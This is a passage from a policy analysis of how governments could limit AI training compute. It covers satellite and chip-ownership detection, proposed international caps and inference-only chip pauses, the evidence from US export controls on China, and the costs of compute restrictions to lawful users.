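Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, and electricity records are also better at revealing large data centres than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

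The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open-source study, whose software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than an outside researcher with public images. But the figure is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents or, with difficulty, even 100,000.

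Company records account for more AI chips than satellites do. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A developer that had all of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days if each chip were as fast as an H100, but it's very unlikely that any single developer has them all.

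Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites accounted for only 15% of the chips, though it was meant to cover the biggest sites, not all of them. The share has probably risen. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, the 15.7 gigawatts in the catalogue in late 2026 would power about 16 million. If the world's stock has kept growing at its recent rate, it is now around 35 to 40 million, so the catalogue would cover about two-fifths.

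Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the threshold falls. Their reasoning about size is convincing, but they assume that the measures for known chips work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that mechanisms for enforcing rules on the chip itself remain largely policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer GPUs, legal obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other. Any of these could hamper enforcement even before the threshold falls.

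### An agreement to cap training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest detailed design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can make it safe, which they think might take decades. They worry mainly about loss of control, though they say a halt would also reduce misuse.

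The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The ban would rule out new training runs as large as those for Kimi K2.5, which took nearly six times the limit, or GPT-4, which took about 21 times the limit.

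Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed reliable ways to check them remotely. A related draft, *Article VII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. It would also let the inspecting agency limit how fast chips exchange data, to help it tell permitted inference from forbidden training.

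The limit of 16 chips fits the ban quite well, because 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed assumed in the table. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in only 18 days, so enforcing the approval rule for small clusters would depend largely on honesty.

The ban itself covers training runs well below the size that satellites can help to detect. A thousand H100s, drawing about a megawatt, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Renting them would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, which thousands of companies could afford. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that intelligence agencies and police look for chips through sales records, mandatory declarations, electricity data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They reject monitoring only new chips because, even if old chips soon became a small share of the total, enough would remain to train a dangerous model.

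The threshold is this low partly to leave a margin, although nobody has caused a catastrophe with a model of GPT-4's size. *AI breakout time*, a forum post about enforcing a pause, argues that existing models help researchers build better ones, so a higher threshold gives other countries less time to react once somebody breaks the agreement.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, because better algorithms would otherwise keep making permitted runs more capable. At the rate of progress they assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Grok 4 in less than six years. The agreement would exempt safe and narrow work such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary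 skills. By their reasoning, a limit on compute without a limit on research would work for only a few years, which greatly weakens the argument for choosing compute limits because they don't restrict ideas.

### Replacing the chips

In early October 2026 a team of 26 researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the team, summarises it in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026). Factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make inference-only chips, which can only run approved models. Someone who stole or smuggled such a chip couldn't use it to build a better model.

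Training and inference use much of the same arithmetic, but training also requires a chip to repeatedly work out how each weight contributed to the error, store many intermediate results and write back new weights. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for these extra steps. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and another member of the team, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could run existing models very efficiently but would be impractical for training new ones.

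The Canadian company Taalas, which AMD agreed to buy in 2026, already makes an extreme version, with a trained model's weights built permanently into the chip. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* quotes analysts who doubt that many firms will want a chip they can't switch to a newer model. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Holliday and two Berkeley colleagues reply that a pause would remove much of this problem, because new frontier models would stop appearing. That seems right, but Taalas can't change the model once a chip has left the factory, so fixing a dangerous flaw discovered later might mean replacing the hardware.

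The pause would last about ten years. Owners would register their existing chips, and inspectors would check that nobody was training with them until inference-only chips replaced them. Scientists could still train models openly at internationally supervised research sites. The proposal needs the same inspections as the Scher agreement during the changeover, but fewer afterwards, because the new chips would prevent most violations.

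Krueger says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician on the team, told Nautilus that he expects the share to be high because AI chips are expensive, so sellers and buyers keep detailed records. An American business that hid a $10 million purchase from the tax authorities would also lose a large deduction.

Tax records are a good reason to expect that governments could find many more chips than the 78% that outsiders have traced to an owner. They are weaker evidence for a figure as high as 99.9%, because smuggled chips are the least likely to have accurate records, and a government that wanted to cheat could keep its own purchases out of the tax system.

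Small differences in the percentage of chips that governments can find matter a great deal. If they found 99.9% of 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would be missing. If these were all H100s in one place, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. At 99%, about 200,000 would be missing, and the same run would take two weeks. Both estimates are pessimistic, because the missing chips would more likely be scattered among many owners.

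How many missing chips are tolerable also depends on what the pause is for. The hardwired pause looks easier to enforce partly because it is meant to prevent less. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and those chips were probably much faster than H100s. So 20,000 missing H100s are unlikely to defeat a pause meant to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models. But the same 20,000 could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit in a day and a half.

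Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into systems that permit only inference. Inspectors could instead check that training stays within agreed limits. This would let some training continue, though Lui accepts that it is arguably harder.

### Training spread over many sites

Enforcement would be harder if developers could train a large model on many small groups of chips. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the chips exchange updates after every step, over links thousands of times faster than a typical internet connection. Newer methods reduce this communication by letting each group train alone for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of its updates.

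In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1 this way, using machines on three continents. It was trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. As of spring 2026, the largest well-documented run over the ordinary internet was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. It used roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

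Companies have done much larger training runs across several of their own data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way, and outside estimates put that run at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But these were big data centres with fast private connections, and such sites are much easier to find than a network of volunteers.

The possibility of spreading out training is therefore a strong objection to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but a weak objection to a limit near the frontier. The best reply is to count chips by owner instead of looking for buildings. A company that registers 10,000 chips has to account for them whether they are in one hall or fifty. This method doesn't help with consumer GPUs, which nobody registers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that better hardware and training methods that need less communication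 will eventually allow consumer GPUs to reach a given threshold.

### Secret factories

Krueger argues that a country that signed an agreement would find it extremely difficult to make chips in secret, because the process is so complex. One of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. China has tried harder than any other country to do without foreign suppliers, yet Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts it at least ten years behind in making the best chips.

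However, a violator could use worse chips if it had enough of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories will become feasible if the amount of compute needed to be dangerous falls far enough. Even then, such a factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so by the time inspectors could no longer find the factory, they would already have lost track of the data centres.

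### What inspectors would see

Inspectors with constant access to a data centre could learn a company's trade secrets, its customers' private data or a government's military plans. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually replace most visits. Until those exist, countries that don't trust the monitoring have only unattractive choices. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says they could reveal everything their chips are running or, as a last resort, turn the chips off. Turning them off would be easy to verify but would also stop uses such as hospital scans and bank fraud checks.

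In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose a milder approach, in which each AI company logs the chip-hours behind every job and publishes how much goes to research on more capable models and how much to serving customers. This would reveal far less than a resident inspector. But Dean and Larsen say the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

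The lower the threshold, the more people have to accept inspections. A rule for sites above 10 megawatts would affect perhaps a thousand data centres, mostly belonging to large organisations. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would also cover the American universities that have 100 to 300 H100s for research, which would have to move their chips or accept inspectors on campus. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before anyone has done harm, and to review regularly which technologies they control. Even with these safeguards, a powerful inspectorate could be used for surveillance.

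### States that refuse to join

Most countries can't make advanced chips, so members could keep them from building large new clusters by refusing to export chips to them. Scher and colleagues would add sanctions and visa bans, and say that members could go further and disrupt a project if a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence. They claim that governments would be ready to do this if leaders understood the danger, not that governments are ready now.

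A refusal by China or the United States would be much more serious. Krueger writes that the hardwired pause doesn't require trusting China, but it may still need China's participation. Holliday says the team studied only a plan in which both countries want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. Fithian thinks that outside pressure could slow either country considerably, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be far harder than agreeing on one.

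Even willing countries might later be tempted to cheat. In Mint, Holliday and his colleagues answer that the two governments would be dealing with each other for years, so one that cheated for a short-term gain could lose more than it gained once the agreement collapsed. This deters a government only if it expects to be caught and expects the gain to be temporary. A government that believed superintelligence would give it a permanent advantage might decide that one successful violation was enough.

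Some restraint may be possible without an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6 to 7 months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less American work to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its companies somewhat and probably keep its lead. This applies to limiting companies' compute or delaying their releases, but not to a complete stop, during which Chinese companies could still catch up with the last American models and then pass them.

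## Reading the evidence from export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. No other restriction aimed at AI chips has lasted as long, so this one provides the best evidence of how much AI hardware such a restriction keeps from buyers and how they get around it.

### What the United States restricted, and why

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sending China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Officials wanted to stop China from using the technology to modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A year later BIS tightened the rules by setting the limits on chip speed that covered the RTX 4090 and by extending licensing to 43 countries, to make it harder for dealers to pass chips on to China.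 It again gave military advantage as the reason.

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to its export controls. By then the aims of the controls had widened. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, officials wanted to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. By this standard, the controls succeed if they slow a Chinese chatbot company, even if the army never uses the chatbot.

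In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), eighteen allies were exempt, and many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. A single buyer could also get the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Officials said they wanted to share the benefits of AI while blocking risky sales. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

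In April that year, the government began to require a licence to export the H20, Nvidia's cut-down chip for China, citing the risk that it could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July officials said they would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology without having access to the best of it.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue. Trump said this would support American jobs and taxpayers while protecting national security. The H200 has more than three times the processing performance the 2023 rule allowed. Since January 2026 exporters have had to show that the sales don't leave American buyers short and have the chips independently tested in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции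 США через облака*, a Russian news report.

The latest rule covers rented computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still use them in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, data centres anywhere in the world have needed a licence to give a Chinese company access to American chips with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres. At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about seven months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's.

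BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that rented chips could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. It exempts the software that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, which BIS doesn't consider a comparable threat. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries, unless the buyer is American.

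BIS now maintains that renting computing capacity to Chinese companies on a large scale has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that the controls did not cover providing computing capacity. Whichever position is legally correct, almost all the evidence so far comes from a period when Chinese companies could rent this capacity in practice.

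### How much compute China has

Officials wanted China to have less compute, to reach advanced AI later and to gain less military benefit from it. The best evidence is about how much compute China has.

The United States received 60 to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. The timing of this increase makes it weak evidence that the controls worked. The American share barely changed in the first two years of the controls, then rose even though the government began to allow sales of better chips to China in the second half of 2025.

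American spending explains the gap in computing power between US and Chinese AI companies at least as well as export controls do. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in a single year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Brookings attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese AI companies to limited capital as well as export controls.

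The quality of China's chips is better evidence that the controls had an effect. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips from 2022 to mid-2026, but less than 10% of the computing power. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), attributes the difference to the controls and to China's reliance on slower chips. Nvidia designed its slower chips for China specifically to meet the American limits, so the connection between the controls and chip quality is quite direct.

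Counting the chips in China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that China had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including about 1 million overseas. According to ServerNews, IFP forecasts 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million overseas. Even if the new rule ended all of this renting, China would still have about 6 million, so the rule could slow the growth of Chinese compute considerably without reducing it below the 2026 level.

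Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's more recent figure is 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, which would be roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each, or about a third of IFP's total for China. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the first covers a single year and the second covers several, but the higher one would mean that the controls failed to stop a very large number of chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a ban on chip sales to China, says that documented smuggling profits are far larger than the budget of BIS.

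### How good Chinese chips are

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an Epoch AI analysis, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that it will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its best 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 and a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total output provides about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia's. Even if every chip were an Ascend 950, a year's production would equal about 750,000 H100s, slightly less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle site has.

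Somala and Bye think the controls on chipmaking machines are a large part of the reason. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't fit as many transistors on a chip as TSMC can. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese replacements for these machines until after 2030. Memory is another bottleneck. Some of Huawei's earlier output also depended on foreign help. TSMC had made around two million Huawei processor dies for another Chinese company before the breach came to light in 2024.

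Huawei is trying to compensate with larger chips and with systems that connect 8,192 of them, but distant chips in these systems exchange data more slowly than neighbouring ones. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips by 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly do this in 2028. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably remain about four years behind until 2030.

### How far Chinese models lag

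A country with much less compute might be expected to have much worse models. Yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which puts the American lead in compute at about 16 to 1. (Epoch AI's count of chips supplied since 2022 gives a lead of only about 7 to 1.)

At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute mentioned earlier, a 16-to-1 lead corresponds to about 21 months. Chinese models lag by about a third of that. Part of the difference arises because a country doesn't put all its compute into its largest training run, and American companies use many of their chips to serve a larger number of customers. Chinese developers also use compute efficiently and can read published research.

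Chinese developers can also distil American models by sending them a very large number of questions and training their own, weaker models on the answers. This lets them benefit from another company's training run without needing the chips for it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

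The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation explains why Chinese developers have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, since each American release would give them a new model to copy. This is plausible, but they would also stay a few months behind if they studied each new American model and imitated its published methods. As mentioned earlier, ChinaTalk estimated that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work so closely. This suggests that following it, by whatever means, closes about half the gap.

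Chinese models may now be falling further behind American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, reported that the lag could reach nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one widely used index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. However, the index's methods had recently changed in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, and American companies had just released several unusually strong models.

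### What Chinese developers say about shortage

In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. A founder may exaggerate a shortage to make a model look more impressive or to attract government support. But other developers have gone to considerable trouble to rent chips abroad, which suggests that they are short of chips too.

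Moonshot is the most specific recent case. It has released major models about six months apart: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. An unnamed person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The person thought Kimi K4 might slip to about mid-2027 and said computing capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall.

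This is good evidence that Moonshot's leaders think chips matter, but it is a forecast about a total loss of access. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and smaller rentals don't need a licence. Moonshot has also been looking for compute in Europe, which the rule also covers, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

Zhipu's delay is harder to attribute to the controls. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. The new rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of a delay that had already begun. One Reuters source attributed part of the delay to American companies' better defences against distillation, and expected the rule to push the release into 2027.

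Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation mostly slows the later training that refines an existing model, while losing remote access to chips would have more effect on the large initial training runs behind a new flagship. If Chan is right, the two measures together could delay Chinese models more than either would alone, and it will be hard to tell afterwards which one caused the delay.

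### Whether the Chinese military has less

There is less public evidence about the original purpose of the controls than about any other. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* mentions that two researchers at Georgetown University found Chinese military purchase orders for Nvidia hardware. The orders are evidence that the Chinese military wants these chips, but they don't show how many it received or how many it would have bought if sales had been legal.

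Military uses may also need far fewer chips than a frontier model. Controls that seriously hamper a company looking for 100,000 chips can easily fail to stop a laboratory that needs eight. They would hardly affect the small models that guide Ukrainian drones. They are more likely to matter for running large numbers of AI hackers or analysts, but outsiders don't know how much compute the Chinese government uses for this.

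### Testing Huang's claims

Jensen Huang said in the interview with Patel that China already has more than enough compute for a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, but his claim should still be checked against the numbers. With 100,000 H100s, a developer could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about five months. China has access to about 46 times that many. Chips of different makes are hard to combine, and most of China's are in use for other work, but a determined government could probably assemble enough for one training run of that size.

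A frontier developer needs much more compute than that, however, because it also has to run experiments and serve customers. More compute also lets a country run more copies of a dangerous model, which was Patel's main worry. Huang may therefore be right that the controls can't keep China from training a particular model, but wrong to conclude that more chips would make little difference.

Huang also argued that China's cheap and plentiful energy makes up for weaker chips, because its companies can use four or ten times as many. Cheap energy does make inefficient chips more affordable to run, but someone has to manufacture the extra chips, and Huawei makes a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huang also said that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. His figure is far above the other estimates, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has all the compute it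 could use.

The claim that controls speed up China's chip industry has more support. Huang pointed out that Nvidia had lost most of its Chinese market while Huawei had a record year. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips, and Huawei has moved up the release of its next training chip by three quarters. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to help a domestic supplier improve.

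But China would probably have built up this industry anyway. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the controls. After the United States allowed H20 sales in 2025, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip, though fear of another American ban may have been one of its reasons. Patel mentioned that Chinese competitors overtook Tesla and Apple in China even though both had sold excellent products there for years. As Huang said, programmers can't change chips as easily as drivers change cars, but DeepSeek's move suggests they will if they have to.

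The effect of export controls also depends on what the United States restricts. Banning chip sales to China increases demand for Huawei's chips, while banning sales of chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. ChinaTalk argues that the machines matter more and criticises the Trump administration for doing almost nothing to tighten the rules on them. A government could in principle allow sales of finished chips but not the machines, which would reduce demand for Huawei's chips without helping it make better ones. China would then have more compute now but would depend on a foreign supplier for longer.

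Chan expects the controls to widen the gap in models at first and to make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. The backfire argument is therefore mainly a prediction. So far, China's chipmakers have become more capable than they were in 2022, but China doesn't have nearly enough chips to replace the ones it can't buy.

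ChinaTalk agrees with Patel that any extra compute helps, because developing better algorithms takes experiments and experiments take compute. This counters the claim that China has passed the point where more chips matter, but it doesn't show that every sale is worth blocking. Ten thousand H200s would add about 0.2% to the compute available to China, while the three million that the Council on Foreign Relations warns about would add about 65%. A government might reasonably allow the smaller sale and refuse the larger.

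### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without export controls. To estimate their effect, an analyst has to guess how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, and they might have bought far fewer than American companies because they had less money. It is also unknown whether DeepSeek would have put so much effort into efficiency if it could have bought all the chips it wanted. If the shortage led it to find better methods, those methods would have offset some of the delay the controls caused.

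The lag of Chinese models behind American ones is a particularly poor measure of the controls' effect. If it stays at six months, a supporter can say that it would have been two months without the controls, and a critic can say that the controls did nothing. Both claims fit the data. The lag also grows when American companies release a run of strong models, even if Chinese developers have as many chips as before.

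Frequent policy changes also make the evidence harder to interpret. The United States made eight major changes to its rules or their enforcement in the four years after October 2022, some tightening them and others loosening them. Chips last for years, so Chinese companies still use hardware they bought legally under earlier rules, and warnings of new limits encourage them to stock up. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on chips bought during three or four different policy periods.

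The chip controls have therefore probably reduced the quality of China's hardware and delayed its best models by some months. The evidence is too weak to say how many months, or to rule out that the controls will lead to better Chinese hardware and models in the long run.

### From one rival to everyone

Export controls target one group of buyers. Demand for Nvidia's best chips exceeds supply, so a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China usually goes to somebody else, and American hospitals and European universities are hardly affected. Export controls therefore provide very little evidence about the harm from reducing total compute, which would leave some lawful users without chips. Lawful users in China have lost something, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

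A government that limited data centres at home would have some advantages over BIS. It could inspect the buildings and fine the owners, and it wouldn't need to trace chips through foreign dealers. But when Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, much of the demand moved to South-East Asia, where they could rent them. Developers facing a limit in one country could likewise build or rent in another, unless the limit also covered their use of compute abroad. The United States took about three years to move from restricting sales through third countries to restricting rentals there.

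A worldwide limit would leave developers fewer places to go for computing power. It would also make distillation less useful, because developers can't copy a stronger model if nobody has built one. For these reasons, a worldwide limit might achieve more than the export controls on China have. But the United States imposed those controls without China's cooperation, by using its influence over a few suppliers. A worldwide limit would need that cooperation, and four years of controls designed to keep China behind may have made it harder to get.

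The controls may also delay misuse by people with no connection to China, although officials don't cite this as a reason for them. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the controls slowed Moonshot from two major releases a year to one, criminals would wait longer for a downloadable model as good as the newest hosted ones, and companies would have more time to fix their software. Researchers and small businesses that rely on the same free models would also wait longer.

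## Weighing the costs and looking for a narrower measure

Unlike the American export controls, a limit on total compute would leave some lawful users with none to buy, so a government considering one has to count their losses. Sastry and colleagues, who set out much of the case for governing compute, also warn that doing so could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, harm the economy and concentrate power. People who defend against misuse also need compute, so a limit could weaken them.

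### Lawful work

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Ohio legislators that ordinary cloud computing still makes up the largest share of data-centre computation (Evans, 2026, *Lawmakers begin data center hearings*). Diorio had a reason to play down AI, which many residents blame for their electricity bills. But his claim is plausible for data centres as a whole, though not for sites full of AI chips, such as Colossus 2. A law that restricted "data centres" without mentioning AI chips would therefore also affect online banking, hospital records and internet-connected home appliances.

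A limit on AI chips would be more targeted but would still restrict beneficial work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, warns that limits on chips constrain medical research and climate modelling just as much as weapons development. That is a fair warning about limits on supply, because nobody can tell from a chip what its buyer will do with it. It is much less true of limits on the size of training runs, since a lot of valuable scientific work needs far less computing power than training a chatbot.

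Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training it took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about three months at the speed assumed earlier. Even the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would leave a run of this size unregulated. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29% more breast cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Such programs can often run on a hospital's own server.

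Some biology models are larger. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just over the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Their exemption for safe and narrow work might cover it. But a model that helps to design a medicine might also help to design a pathogen, which is why President Biden's order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Regulators may therefore be least willing to exempt the models that could help medicine most.

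If a government limited the supply of chips or data centres, prices would rise, and the users with the least money would give up compute first. A university group with $100,000 can rent 50,000 chip-hours at $2 each but only 25,000 at $4. A frontier developer might well pay if the cost of its training run rose from $139 million to $278 million. A general shortage could therefore take compute away from cancer researchers while hardly affecting the training runs that worry supporters of restrictions.

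### Power, privacy and defence

Restrictions can also strengthen whoever keeps access to compute. If a government stopped companies from building data centres, the existing ones would keep running, and the five leading developers already hold over a third of the world's AI computing capacity. Newcomers could then get compute only by renting or buying it from established owners. The Institute for Law & AI cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain lobbying power and capture their regulators.

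But a cap on the size of training runs would reduce concentration, because it would bind the largest developers and leave their smaller competitors room to catch up. Concentration also has advantages for safety. Regulators have fewer companies to watch, and the companies may feel less pressure to cut corners. AI computing is already very concentrated, so the question is how much more concentrated a particular restriction would make it.

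The loss of privacy depends on what the authorities want to know. Cloud companies already measure each customer's chip-hours and energy use, because they charge for them. Reporting the totals for a few very large customers would reveal little about anyone else. Checking what customers compute is much more intrusive, since a chatbot's inference records can include medical questions, business plans and conversations with a lawyer. An inspector who only needs to know whether a cluster is training a new model shouldn't need to read those records.

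A general limit on running AI models may hurt defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs to break into only one badly protected network, while defenders have to check every network. By the earlier rough estimate, one attack in the British test used about 10 H100-hours. Testing a million company networks in a similar way every month would take about 14,000 H100s running continuously. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but defence on this scale would still need a data centre, unlike a single attack.

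The Institute for Law & AI describes a choice between strengthening defenders and weakening attackers. It recommends strengthening defence where possible, but makes an exception for harms like nuclear attack, against which no good defence exists. The argument for relying on defence is stronger for hacking than for biological threats, because software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it, while protecting a whole population against a new virus is much harder.

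### The least restrictive means

A restriction can do more good than harm and still be the wrong choice, because a milder measure might achieve the same thing. American courts have long asked whether a less restrictive measure would work when a law burdens a fundamental right. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to write this test into a law on computing, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

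The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources". The definition is broad enough to include both data centres and slide rules. It covers any digital or analogue tool, system or infrastructure that helps people compute, store, send or use information, and it gives hardware, software, algorithms, sensors and networks as examples.

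If the state or a local government restricts these resources and infringes people's rights to property and free expression by doing so, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), a technology trade group's testimony for a similar bill, calls this standard strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to legislation. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the government must produce evidence rather than rely on a plausible worry.

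The legislature listed some interests that count as compelling:

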